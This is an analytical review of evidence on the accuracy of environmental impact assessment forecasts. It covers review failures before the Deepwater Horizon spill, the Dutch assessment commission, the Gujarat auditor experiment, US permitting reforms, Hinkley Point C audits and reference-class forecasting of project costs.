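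The forecasts were uncertain enough for this to matter. The team could compare 24 of them, from 11 cases, with later measurements. Ten were within 10% or inside the stated range or limit, seven missed by 10% to 25%, and seven missed by more. The ten successes include three forecasts given as ranges and three recommended limits on tunnel leakage, which builders could meet by adding more sealant. Only four of the other 18 forecasts were within 10%.

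Tennøy and colleagues recommend ranges because every range and limit proved correct. A range shows that the figure is uncertain, but any range will prove correct if it is wide enough, so it also needs a stated probability that the outcome will fall within it.

Canadian assessors also wrote little about uncertainty. In 12 assessments of large projects, Lees and colleagues found 151 mentions of uncertainty, none of which explained it in depth. Three assessments did not mention it. Assessors often wrote "might", "where feasible" or "as soon as possible", and a reader could not tell whether they lacked knowledge or did not want to commit.

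*Uncertainty in EIA* (Larsen, 2022) cites a case in Greenland where assessors wrote that a mine's infrastructure "seems to be able to avoid any conflicts with the cultural heritage sites". "Seems" could cover a small doubt or a large one. EU law now requires the developer's report to describe the main uncertainties, but a developer could list them without saying how large they are.

### Mitigation without evidence that it works

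In 13 of the 68 statements in the international review, assessors judged each impact's significance before and after mitigation. They proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts and concluded that 425 of them (95%) would no longer be significant. Singh and colleagues found no statement in which assessors had documented both how effective the measures were and how uncertain that effectiveness was.

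The review examined only documents, so it cannot show how many of the 425 judgements were wrong. But mitigation had failed at most of the American mines that Kuipers and colleagues audited, so a success rate of 95% needs evidence. Across all 68 statements, the median number of significant project impacts was only two. This could be because the early steps of an EIA stop the most harmful proposals, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, or because assessors' methods are biased against finding significant harm.

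In every statement, assessors relied on professional judgement for most or all of their decisions about significance. Nearly half of the statements also had numerical thresholds for some impacts. Judgement can be accurate, but in 69% of the statements the assessors did not clearly describe their criteria, so nobody else could check their reasoning.

Assessors also limited how long the mitigation had to work. Nine mines in the sample were at risk of producing acid drainage, which can last for decades or centuries. Only one assessment team looked that far ahead, and most of the statements for these mines covered no more than four years after closure.

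The proposed extension of Fording River, a coal mine in British Columbia, included mitigation for the loss of high-elevation grassland. Paredes and Bedford describe the uncertainty as high because the work is complex and there is a lack of evidence that it has succeeded before. They recommend basing forecasts on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes provide a starting estimate. For example, if restorers had tried to recreate such grassland at ten mines and succeeded at two, an official would have reason to doubt that an eleventh attempt would work. Without records of those attempts, the official would have to rely on the assessor's confidence.

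At the Aquarius gold mine in Ontario, the assessors wrote that "no environmental effects are anticipated in the event of restoration failure". They expected the wetland to recover naturally, but more slowly. Their statement implies that the delay would not harm the animals living there, which is another forecast that needed evidence.

Some mitigation measures rely on the people affected to carry them out. *Including Health in Environmental Assessments of Major Transport Infrastructure Projects* reports that the impact statement for Sydney's WestConnex M4 East motorway included, as mitigation for construction noise, residents keeping their windows and doors shut and spending little time outdoors. Even if everyone complied, losing the use of a garden would be another effect of the project.

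### Are wholly unforeseen effects really rare?

The large audits each found only a few unforeseen effects, but such counts depend partly on how broadly the auditor defines an effect. At Romeriksporten, an auditor with a category for "leakage" would record an underestimate, while one with a category for "bogs" would record an omission.

The auditor's starting point probably matters more. Most auditors take the forecasts in a statement and check what happened to each, so they have little reason to look for effects on, say, a bog that the assessors never mentioned. Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad identified the wrong focus in scoping, the step where assessors choose which effects to study, as a source of error in an early presentation of their study, *Prediksjoner, usikkerhet og etterprøvbarhet i fagutredninger og konsekvensutredninger* (2003). Their full study then excluded that step. Singh and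 colleagues likewise counted only the impacts that assessors had listed.

Scoping often appears weak. Only three of the 68 statements documented a model of cause and effect used to help assessors decide which impacts to study. Elsewhere in the Norwegian book, Tesli and colleagues report two assessors' marks for the scoping of ten projects. For seven of the projects, at least one assessor gave a low mark for whether planners had considered if they knew enough about the possible environmental effects. Weak scoping makes omissions more likely, though it does not prove that effects were missed.

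Audits are even less likely to reveal a danger the statement omitted if that danger is rare. If assessors leave out a one-in-a-thousand risk, such as a blowout at an oil well, the accident will almost certainly not happen during the audit period.

A better test would start with a list of effects compiled by people who have not read the statement. Suppose biologists and residents identify 20 effects of a project, and the assessors had forecast 15 of them. That suggests the assessors forecast about 75% of the project's effects, however many others they listed. The true share could be lower, because the assessors and the people compiling the list may overlook the same slow or invisible changes.

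Molefe's South African audit came close to this test, but it covered only construction, whose effects are among the easiest to see. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that assessors rarely miss effects that people later notice.

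## Which reviews caught errors before approval?

Reviewers often find that an impact statement lacks important information, but there is little evidence on how often they find forecasting errors. The best figures come from the Netherlands, where an independent commission judged that 58 of the 64 reports it reviewed in 2023 lacked essential information. Authorities supplemented only 16. In the United States, public comments often lead agencies to change a project, but that is different from correcting a forecast. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, four outside bodies could have challenged a badly wrong forecast, but none did.

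| Review | Best available figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Comment by other US agencies | Four outside bodies missed the same error | One case, known because it ended in disaster |
| US public comment | Agencies credited comments for new or altered alternatives in 69 of 108 cases | Changes to projects |
| UK planning officers | Asked for more information in about 70% of cases | Requests |
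| Dutch expert commission | 58 of 64 reports incomplete | Missing information |
| Norwegian quality assurance | About four in five projects finished within budget | Costs after review |
| Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat | 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Pollution readings |

### Deepwater Horizon: four reviewers and one wrong estimate

On 20 April 2010, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP about 50 miles off Louisiana, killed eleven people. A seabed device meant to seal the well failed, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped before engineers stopped the flow in July. *Through Another's Eyes* (Doremus, 2011) traces the reviews that came before the drilling.

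The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, both leased the seabed to oil companies and wrote the impact statements. For its 2007–2012 leasing programme, it estimated spill sizes from past averages in the Gulf: 1,500 barrels from a platform, 4,600 from a pipeline and 5,300 from a tanker. MMS did not analyse a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well, or ask whether the old averages still applied as drilling moved into deeper water. It cited a single Norwegian experiment, at a depth of less than 1,000 metres, to support its assumption that oil from a deep blowout would rise to the surface, where crews could use standard methods. It also assumed the oil would not reach the coast.

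A second statement, covering the lease sales in the central and western Gulf, forecast one or two spills over the life of the facilities, most likely of 4,600 barrels each. The actual spill was more than 1,000 times that size. The statement presented the risk of a spill as minimal, even though its authors knew that blowout preventers often failed and that companies were losing control of wells more often.

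| Outside reviewer | What it was supposed to check | What it did about the spill forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Both impact statements | Raised other concerns about the first; did not object to the second, but asked for more on responding to distant spills |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Effects on endangered birds and other wildlife | Agreed that harm was unlikely and analysed no further |
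| National Marine Fisheries Service | Effects on endangered marine species | Demanded a formal consultation, then accepted the forecast |
| State of Louisiana | Consistency with the state's coastal plan | Did not object |

The Fish and Wildlife Service agreed even though MMS had conceded that a spill in the wrong place could wipe out the whooping cranes that winter on the Texas coast. The fisheries service did more work, but its biologists based their estimate of the harm to sea turtles on MMS's forecast of three spills of about 4,600 barrels in 40 years, so the error in that forecast carried over into their conclusion. The four reviews therefore provided much less protection than four independent estimates would have.

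MMS had better information. In 2000, its own staff had written that deepwater drilling could cause spills "greatly larger than those previously analyzed", and that blowouts would be harder to control in deep water. BP's plan for the well, submitted in February 2009, included a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, nearly three times the average rate at which the oil later escaped. BP assured MMS that it could contain and clean up such a spill.

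MMS approved the plan two months later under a categorical exclusion, a rule that exempts a whole class of actions from detailed assessment. No other federal agency reviewed the approval. The EPA and the wildlife agencies had reviewed documents that left out the blowout but never examined the one that included it. Because the government had already sold the lease, it had 30 days to review the plan and could reject it only if drilling would probably cause serious harm.

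### What an outside reviewer needs

Doremus argues that outside review works only if reviewers understand why the task matters, can concentrate on the decisive parts of the analysis, and have the right expertise. All three were missing in the Gulf.

Federal agencies sent a small group of EPA staff 250 to 300 draft impact statements a year and almost as many final ones. The Fish and Wildlife Service received about 35,000 requests for consultation. Reviewers with that workload will treat most documents as routine unless they see a reason not to, and MMS's reassuring tone made its documents seem routine.

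The documents were also long and hard to follow. MMS's conclusions about birds, fisheries and tourism all depended on the expected size of a spill, but readers had to work out that connection for themselves. Judging the size estimate required an engineer who understood deepwater wells, but the wildlife agencies specialised in animals. Doremus suggests that agencies train or hire people with the missing skills, or consult bodies such as the National Academy of Engineering.

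Doremus wants agencies to analyse the worst case for any project with a small or uncertain chance of disaster, to get reviewers' attention. US rules explicitly required this from 1978 until the Reagan administration dropped the requirement in 1986. A worst-case analysis of the BP well would have combined the highest expected pressure, the size of the reservoir, the worst season for a blowout and unfavourable winds and currents.

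The argument is strongest where one agency approves many similar projects. If each of 1,000 wells has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous blowout, the chance of at least one blowout is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A reviewer who assesses each well separately would miss this combined risk.

But BP's plan included a worst case, and it made no difference. After the disaster, MMS's successor wrote a detailed analysis of a catastrophic spill for a 2011 lease sale, but put it in an appendix and stated in the main text that earlier impact estimates needed no revision. A worst-case figure helps only if a reviewer sees it and has the time and skill to question the assurances that come with it.

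The Gulf reviews are a single case, and Doremus studied them because they failed. When a reviewer's comments prevent a disaster, there is much less to investigate. A reviewer can also be right and change nothing. For example, the EPA correctly warned about one of the projects Culhane audited, but the Army Corps of Engineers rejected the warning.

### Public comment and the courts

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 US environmental impact statement processes spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives under consideration in 78 of them, and credited public comments in 69. They changed the mitigation in 45, and credited comments in all 45.

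These are large effects, but an agency has a reason to say it listened. It also might have made some of the changes anyway. Nor do the changes show that the public found mistakes in the forecasts. If residents persuade an agency to move a road because of the noise, the noise forecast may still have been accurate. Checking the forecast is harder for the public because, as Doremus points out, it takes money and expertise.

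Most federal decisions get less scrutiny than an impact statement involves. According to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, agencies write impact statements for only 1% of an estimated 50,000 decisions a year under NEPA. For the rest, agencies use shorter assessments or categorical exclusions, like the one that covered BP's well.

Courts check whether the agency followed the procedure and explained its reasoning, but they do not rerun its model. Agencies' win-loss record in court is therefore a poor measure of how many bad forecasts courts catch. An agency can lose because it ignored an alternative, even if all its forecasts are right, or win with a forecast that later proves badly wrong.

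But courts can make other reviewers more effective. Doremus cites research showing that environmental groups do better in NEPA cases when another agency's comments support them. That gives the agency proposing a project a reason to take critical comments seriously.

The threat of a lawsuit also affects how agencies write. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) describes agencies "bulletproofing" their environmental reviews to survive unpredictable judges. Some of that work may correct errors, but some probably just lengthens the statement, making it harder for a reviewer to find the assumption that everything else depends on.

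### Where the evidence is mostly opinion

In the UK, local planning officers usually review the developer's statement themselves. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) collects a dozen studies of how much such statements affect decisions in the UK and elsewhere. In most of these studies, researchers asked officials, developers or consultants for their views.

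How much influence planning officers attributed to environmental assessments depended heavily on the question they were asked. In a 1997 study of 40 UK decisions, 35% of officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. But only one said the decision would have gone the other way without it, and 47% said it had made no difference. The summary reports that officials wrote at the time did not reflect the influence they later described.

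An earlier UK study compared officers' opinions of 22 statements with the results of a formal checklist. Officers considered 70% of the statements satisfactory, but only 23% passed the checklist. The sample was small, and a checklist tests whether a document is complete and clear, not whether its forecasts will come true. Still, reviewers who judge by general impression seem to miss many gaps that a checklist would reveal.

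Officers asked for more information in about 70% of cases, including many where they had called the statement satisfactory. Nobody recorded how many replies changed a forecast.

### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment is an independent body established by Dutch law. Its *Types of advisory report* describes two points at which it can give advice. Before work on a report starts, the authority may ask the commission what the report should cover. Once the report is finished, the commission's review is mandatory for many projects and plans before the authority decides. The commission assembles a working group of experts for each subject, so it comes closer than the Gulf agencies to having the expertise that Doremus recommends.

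| Year | Reports with important information missing | Supplemented and reviewed again | Complete after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 66% | About half | – |
| 2016 | 63% | Just under half | – |
| 2017 | 70% | Half | 80% |
| 2019 | Most | A third | 60% |
| 2023 | 91% (58 of 64) | 28% (16 of 58) | 38% (6 of 16) |
| 2024 | – | 25 reports | 32% (8 of 25) |

The figures up to 2019 come from the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *Annual report 2015*, *Annual report 2016*, *Advisory reports in the Netherlands* and *Fall in number of advisory reports continued in 2019*. The figures for 2023 come from its *Annual report 2023*, and those for 2024 come from Commissie mer (2026), cited under the commission's Dutch name.

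In 2017, 30% of the reports were complete when they arrived. Additions completed roughly another 28% (0.70 × 0.5 × 0.8), so the review nearly doubled the share of complete reports. In 2023 the review also doubled the share, but only from 9% (six reports) to 19% (12 reports). The commission can point out missing information, but the authority chooses whether to add it. For the other 52 reports, the authority may have decided without the information, added it without asking for a second review, or not decided yet.

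The rise in incomplete reports may have causes other than worse work by Dutch assessors. The commission's *Annual report 2021* points to frequent changes in the rules for calculating nitrogen emissions, some of which came after assessors had finished their reports. That year the commission also reviewed 21 long-term environmental strategies, a relatively new kind of document, and found none of their reports complete. Mandatory reviews had fallen from almost 200 in 2013 to 45 in 2019, so the mix of projects may have changed too.

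The gaps were often serious. In 2021, the report on flights at Schiphol, the country's main airport, lacked information on noise levels and on nitrogen and carbon dioxide emissions. A report on gas production near the Wadden Sea, a World Heritage site, left out important information about subsidence and breeding birds. In both cases the commission recommended adding the information before the decision.

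All these figures describe what was missing from reports. They don't show whether the forecasts were accurate, or whether the additions made them more accurate. An audit could test this by comparing outcomes for projects whose reports the authority completed with those for projects whose reports it didn't.

The commission may do more good before anyone writes the report. It advised on the scope of 50 studies in 2023, and every time it recommended investigating more than the authority had proposed. Advice at this stage can prevent omissions that are hard to find in an audit. In 2021, three-quarters of the reports it judged adequate (leaving aside some problems with protected nature areas) had received such advice, and the commission concluded that early advice improves reports. It did not say what share of the inadequate reports had received advice, and its conclusion would be convincing if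 that share were much lower. Authorities that ask for optional advice may also be more careful to begin with.

The commission spent €3.45 million on its Dutch work in 2023 and issued 139 pieces of advice, or about €25,000 each, which is little compared with the cost of a major project.

### Outside checks on cost forecasts in Norway

Since 2000, Norway's finance ministry has required an outside check of the cost estimate for the largest state projects before parliament approves the money. Consultants from the ministry's approved list make their own estimate instead of only commenting on the one they receive. In 2005 the ministry added an earlier check of whether the government has chosen the right kind of project.

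The consultants estimate how likely a project is to stay within different costs. Parliament usually sets the budget limit near the figure that the project has an 85% chance of staying within, so the forecasts can be tested as a group. If they are well calibrated, about 85% of projects should finish within that figure. *Investing for Impact* (Samset and Volden, 2013) found that about 80% of the first 40 or so did, which is close.

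This is a good record for large public projects, but it does not show how much the outside check contributed, because Norway did not leave a random group of projects unchecked for comparison, and a generous limit is easier to meet than a single best estimate. If Norwegian costs grow as Swedish ones did, mostly before the final estimate, the check before parliament's vote comes too late to catch most of the increase. This is one argument for the earlier check.

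### Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Norwegian consultants answer to the finance ministry, not to the agency that wants the road. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of such an arrangement on readings of existing pollution, rather than on forecasts.

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random 233 of 473 factories over two years. For those factories:

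- the researchers assigned the auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- a second team repeated a random sample of the readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

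The experiment assigned factories at random, which makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of countries or agencies. But it tested the four changes almost entirely together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeated readings.

That limits what it implies for impact statements. A second team can check a pollution reading within days, but nobody can check a ten-year forecast before approval. Reviewers could repeat the baseline measurements or rerun the model, and monitoring after approval could check the outcome. Randomly assigning consultants and paying them centrally would be easier to apply to impact statements. This would stop a developer from picking the consultant with the lowest estimate, as in the earlier example of five consultants. Individual forecasts would be just as inaccurate, but their errors would no longer favour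 the project.

### US review since 2025

American agencies have moved towards faster review with fewer outside checks. The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling of May 2025, on the Utah railway, made courts less likely to overturn an approval on the grounds that the agency left out the effects of related but separate projects.

The Interior Department, which still oversees offshore drilling, replaced most of its NEPA regulations after the White House's Council on Environmental Quality repealed those covering the whole government. The department's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in force since 24 February, moved most of its procedures into an internal handbook that the department can change more quickly. The department kept binding rules on emergencies, categorical exclusions and statements that applicants or contractors prepare. After public comments,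 it added rules on how other agencies take part.

Categorical exclusions have become easier to use. Interior Department bureaus can rely on another agency's decision that an exclusion applies, and can combine several exclusions to cover one project. The department also shortened the list of special circumstances that rule out an exclusion. One it removed was a "highly controversial" environmental effect. The department explained that officials had often misread this as covering any dispute about a project, and that a separate entry still covers highly uncertain effects. But in Culhane's audit, forecasts on controversial subjects were the least accurate, so a dispute about the size of an effect was a useful reason to look more closely.

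The new procedures also include the page limits and deadlines that Congress set in 2023. Shorter statements might help reviewers find the important assumptions, as Doremus wanted, but tighter deadlines leave them less time to check those assumptions.

Supporters of the changes point to delay and cost. Bagley notes that urban rail costs three times as much per mile in the United States as in other developed countries, and he finds strong support for the claim that federal permitting substantially hinders building. But he says existing studies can't reliably estimate the burden, partly because nobody can count the projects that developers never propose. He thinks most of the burden comes from agencies and developers protecting themselves against lawsuits, so only reforms that reduce the risk of lawsuits will ease it much.

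In autumn 2026, Congress was considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would go in this direction. The Institute for Progress calls it the most comprehensive permitting bill yet (*How the Permitting Deal Works*, 2026). In a critical memo, Bookbinder accepts that it would make renewable energy projects easier to approve and improve policy on power lines, but argues that it would exempt more projects from review and make what was left of NEPA unenforceable in court (*Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). Sankar makes the same case about enforcement in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026), published by the environmental law group Earthjustice. Farber finds it remarkable that reformers want to weaken NEPA further when it has already lost much of its force over the past three years (*What’s Left of NEPA?*,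 2026).

Bagley expects little from a shorter deadline for lawsuits, and Bookbinder does not much mind the bill's 150-day limit, because opponents usually sue quickly anyway. Both think the important question is what a court can do once someone sues. They disagree about whether that threat does more good than harm. The answer depends partly on how often fear of a lawsuit leads an agency to correct a forecast, which neither has measured.

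The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) that Congress also has to pay for enough agency staff to do permitting well. The reviewers in the Gulf had the legal power to question MMS's estimate but lacked the time and the engineers to do it.

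## Does checking outcomes after approval improve later forecasts?

Checking outcomes can improve later forecasts, but there is little evidence of this in environmental impact assessment, where few people use the results when forecasting the next project's effects. The clearest improvement was in UK transport, where the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government began adjusting cost estimates for the overruns on past projects. However, larger budgets could explain much of that fall, and individual projects still missed their budgets by wide margins.

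### The follow-up loop and where it breaks

Follow-up has four steps. Once the coastal sewage works is running, someone counts the bacteria at the beach and then compares the count with the forecast. If the count is too high, the operator repairs the lamps. Finally, the consultants work out why the forecast was wrong and change the model they will use for the next works. The first three steps help the project that pays for them, but the fourth mostly helps other people's projects.

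*Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* (Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues) cites frequent criticism that developers and regulators neglect follow-up. Academics have audited many forecasts, but as research outside the formal process, so nobody has to act on what they find.

Checking outcomes often fails to improve later forecasts because there is no usable baseline from before the project started. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) describes Rabbit Lake, a uranium mine in Saskatchewan whose owner had collected about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish over two decades. But the procedure for testing fish changed three times in the 1980s, and quality problems made two further years of results unusable. In 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots set up in 1979. A review panel concluded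 that there were few comparable data on how the mine had affected fish, which were important to local people.

The stated purpose of the monitoring programme at Hibernia, an oil platform built in Newfoundland, was to test the forecasts of social and economic effects. Auditors later identified 86 forecasts that were suitable for testing, but found no monitoring data for 67 of them and inadequate data for another 11. Testing the remaining eight revealed large errors in the job forecasts. For the first year of construction, assessors had forecast about three times as many jobs as there were. For the peak year, they had forecast 2,265 jobs, and the actual number was 4,019.

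Another obstacle is that most clients don't pay for follow-up checks. Ann Joyner, an environmental planner, told Canadian Consulting Engineer that consultants use formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from houses, but seldom go back to ask whether the noise and dust affected residents as predicted. By the time residents are affected, the consultants have usually finished the job, and an error has no consequences for them unless a future client hears about it. The same article reports one success, in water treatment, where permits required monitoring and engineers used the results to improve later projects.

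### Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, is one of the few large projects whose forecasts researchers have checked during construction. A group of local councils that host or expect nuclear projects paid for two audits, in 2019 and 2024. Oxford Brookes University's *Hinkley Point C Peak Construction* (2024) reports the results of both. Where a type of effect has two ratings, the forecasts were more accurate on some measures than on others.

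| Type of effect | Early construction | Near the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | Mostly good / mixed | Very accurate / poor |
| Workers' accommodation | Mixed | Mostly good / mixed |
| Community and health | Mostly good | Very accurate / mixed |
| Transport | Mostly good / mixed | Very accurate / poor |
| Nature, noise, air and water | Mixed / no data | Mostly good / no data |

The environmental forecasts were the hardest to check. The developer, EDF, reported no breaches of the noise and air-quality limits, but the auditors could not find enough published measurements to confirm this. They had pointed out the same gap in 2019. EDF and the councils had since set up an environmental monitoring group, but its reports contained few numbers.

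The ratings also mix accuracy with good performance. Assessors had forecast that firms in the region would win £1.5 billion of contracts, and by the end of 2023 the firms had won £5.3 billion. The auditors gave this their top rating, even though the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5.

The most important error was in workforce size. EDF originally forecast a peak of 5,600 workers on site. After an internal review in 2019, it raised the figure to 8,600 and published new forecasts of the local effects in 2022. By the summer of 2023 there were already 9,789 workers, although a change in the counting rule added slightly to that total. EDF then began planning for more than 12,000. Morby reported in *Hinkley Point C hits peak build with 26,000 jobs* (2025) that about 12,000 people were working on the site and another 3,000 would join within a year.

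Some accurate percentages hid this error. In summer 2024, 35% of the workers were local, close to the revised forecast of 38%. But landlords and head teachers are affected by the number of incoming workers, which was about 6,700 (65% of 10,262), compared with 3,700 in the original forecast.

Checking led EDF to revise the forecast, but the revised forecast was still far too low. EDF had explained the first increase partly by a greater overlap between the civil engineering and the mechanical and electrical work, and it gave the same reason for the second, so the planners had identified the right cause but underestimated its size.

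They could also have looked at other projects. An earlier audit by the same university had found that forecasters at Sizewell B, the previous British nuclear power station, considerably underestimated how fast the construction workforce would grow. Sizewell B, Hibernia and Hinkley Point C all needed many more workers than expected, though three large projects are too few to establish a rule.

Oxford Brookes University found only limited references to its 2019 audit in the developer's impact statement for the next station, Sizewell C, though most of that statement was complete before the audit came out. The Suffolk councils cited the audit extensively when they argued for better monitoring. The auditors now ask whether the Sizewell C workforce forecast is also too low.

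### Should follow-up check what was expected or what was wanted?

Canadian law required follow-up programmes to verify that an assessment was accurate and its mitigation effective. Noble and Storey argue that follow-up should focus on "what was wanted", but the accuracy requirement directs it to "what was expected". They would replace both requirements with a single check of whether the project met its environmental objectives.

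Their best example is Hibernia, where planners feared that thousands of workers would overwhelm the small towns nearby, so they designed a self-contained camp for up to 1,500 people and planned how to enlarge it. The forecast for the peak year was too low by almost half, but the towns avoided serious disruption because the camp could grow. At Sizewell B, researchers monitored the effects well, but the developer managed them badly. Criminal offences, mostly related to alcohol, rose from about 26 a month in 1989 to 50 a month in early 1990.

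Noble and Storey accept that checking accuracy has scientific value, but they see little evidence that it has improved forecasting methods, and they doubt that developers will pay for research that mainly helps others. Design changes also make many forecasts obsolete, as at Redcar. They would rather spend the money on detecting problems early. At the Ekati diamond mine in northern Canada, an independent monitoring agency identified changes in oxygen levels under the winter ice, which led to better management of the mine.

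This is a good argument against testing every sentence in an impact statement, but a weaker one against testing the few forecasts on which approval depends. An official has to approve or reject the next project before there is any outcome to manage, and without a record of how earlier forecasts turned out, the official can't tell whether a confident forecaster is reliable. Good management also depends on that record. For example, the Hibernia planners had to decide how much room to leave for a bigger camp, and the size of past errors would have been the best guide.

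Objectives also need checking. A developer can meet them all by choosing easy ones, and a project can meet them by luck. The same data would often show both whether a project needs adjusting and how accurate its forecast was. For example, a camp manager can use a quarterly count of workers to decide whether to order more beds, and an auditor can compare that count with the forecast.

### Reference-class forecasting, step by step

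Reference-class forecasting is the most direct way to use a record of past errors. It starts from the outcomes of similar projects. Its advocates call this the "outside view", as opposed to the "inside view", which builds an estimate from the details of one project.

Suppose a council's engineers estimate that a bypass will cost £110 million, including £10 million for unforeseen problems. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) supplies the figures for a correction:

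1. Take out the £10 million, because the data on past projects compare the final cost with an estimate that has no such allowance. This leaves £100 million.
2. Choose a reference class. The government has data on 977 roads in many countries, with estimates from the stage of the full business case.
3. Find the spread of past overruns. Half of the roads went over by 16% or less, and 80% went over by 47% or less.
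4. Decide how much risk to accept. A budget of £116 million gives an even chance of being enough, and £147 million gives an 80% chance.
5. Ask whether this bypass is riskier or safer than the others. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), a planner should depart from the outside view only with clear and reliable evidence.

The choice of class also changes the budgets. A class of only the 202 British roads would give £118 million and £137 million, which makes the cautious budget £10 million smaller. The right budget also depends on who holds the money, because a government funding many roads has to cover the average overrun. As with the Swedish projects, a few very large overruns pull that average above the median. It is 22% even without the most extreme cases. A government that budgeted £116 million for each of 100 such roads would have £11.6 billion, but would probably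 need about £12.2 billion.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the correction moves the estimate towards the average for the class and widens the range around it. Nobody needs to know why earlier estimates were too low, because the recorded overruns already include the effects of any optimism, misstatement or selection. But adding 16% to every road's estimate doesn't show which road will cost double. The method can also miss an outcome more extreme than any in the record, a serious limitation for rare disasters such as a deepwater blowout.

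The same method would work for environmental effects if the data existed. In the audit of American mines, 11 of the 18 favourable forecasts for surface water were wrong, so an official reading a similar forecast for a new mine could start from a 61% chance that it is wrong. That figure is rough, partly because the auditors had to choose mines whose records they could obtain. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding past projects with valid data as the hardest part of the method, which is a practical reason to keep follow-up records.

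### Did official uplifts improve later estimates?

The UK Treasury made reference-class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. The next year, the Department for Transport sorted its schemes into groups with similar risks and gave each group an uplift, a percentage to add to the estimated cost. The department's current guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, still requires an adjustment based on similar projects.

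Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, tested the results of the change by comparing 39 large British transport projects approved after it with 50 British projects from an earlier review and 68 American transport projects from the same period as the 39. The American planners had estimated costs by computer simulation, without reference classes.

| Projects | Average overrun | Finished within budget | Target |
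|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before uplifts | 38% | – | – |
| UK, with uplifts | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| US, without uplifts | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The American comparison rules out some other explanations, such as better construction technology in both countries. The American budgets were supposed to be more cautious, yet fewer projects stayed within them. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the "before" group is an imperfect match because it covered large public projects in general, not only transport.

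A bigger problem is that Park calculated the 5% by comparing final costs with budgets that included the uplift. If the Treasury adds money to every budget, overruns shrink even if the engineers estimate no better than before. Final costs for individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which suggests that large errors remained. So the uplifts seem to have removed most of the average error, which is valuable to a treasury, but nobody has shown that they made the estimate for any one project much more precise.

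Park also counted only finished projects, and only cost increases after the design was complete. Much of the cost growth happens earlier, as it did in Sweden. The eight privately financed projects had an average overrun of 9%, compared with 1% for 11 such projects in the earlier review, although both groups are very small.

Other evidence adds less. The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates with uplifts and contingencies were reasonably accurate, rising by 7% on average between planning stages. Most other studies apply the method to projects whose costs are already known. For example, *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes a test that removed each of 18 projects in turn and calculated an uplift from the other 17. The median uplift would have covered the overrun on nine of the 18, which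 the report treats as validation. But if the uplift is the median overrun of the other 17, any 18 different overruns would give the same result. That median is always higher than the removed project's overrun when the overrun is among the nine smallest, and lower when it is among the nine largest.

Promoters may also lower their estimates to offset the uplift. If a council knows that officials will add 16% and wants the final figure to be £100 million, it can submit an estimate of £86 million. Park reports that Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into transport planning, expected it to achieve little where political pressure was the main cause of error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work it comes from, thought it could also correct deliberate misstatement if an independent agency did the checking. Park's results are more consistent with Kahneman's view, but they aren't conclusive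 without a measure of how much misstatement there was to correct.

### Why weather forecasters learn faster

The economist Henri Theil once found that predicting the same weather for tomorrow as today would have been more accurate than the official forecasts. Forecasts have improved greatly since then. Much of the progress came from satellites and faster computers, but daily feedback lets meteorologists learn whether each change to a model helps. They also compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, such as "no change", which few impact assessors do.

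| | Weather forecasts | Project forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Days | Years or decades |
| Similar forecasts | Many every day | A few a year for one consultant |
| Measurements | Standard and routine | Often missing, changed or unpublished |
| Effect on the outcome | None | The developer may add mitigation or redesign the project |
| Missing outcomes | Few | Every rejected project |

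A forecaster's errors are harder to detect in a small sample because chance affects the results more. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 90% chance, but only 80% of them happen. Over 365 independent forecasts, the observed share would typically be within about two percentage points of 80%, so the overconfidence would be obvious. Over 20 forecasts, it would typically vary by about nine points, and the forecaster could easily seem well calibrated. An assessor who completes two statements a year and waits ten years for the results would need 20 years to collect 20 outcomes.

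Assessors could meet some of these conditions by pooling their results. Oxford Brookes University recommends that developers and councils agree on indicators before the application, publish the data every year and have an independent body compare them with the forecasts. A public archive would then let assessors learn from projects they had never worked on. The auditors think this could be affordable if it used existing data and covered only significant effects.

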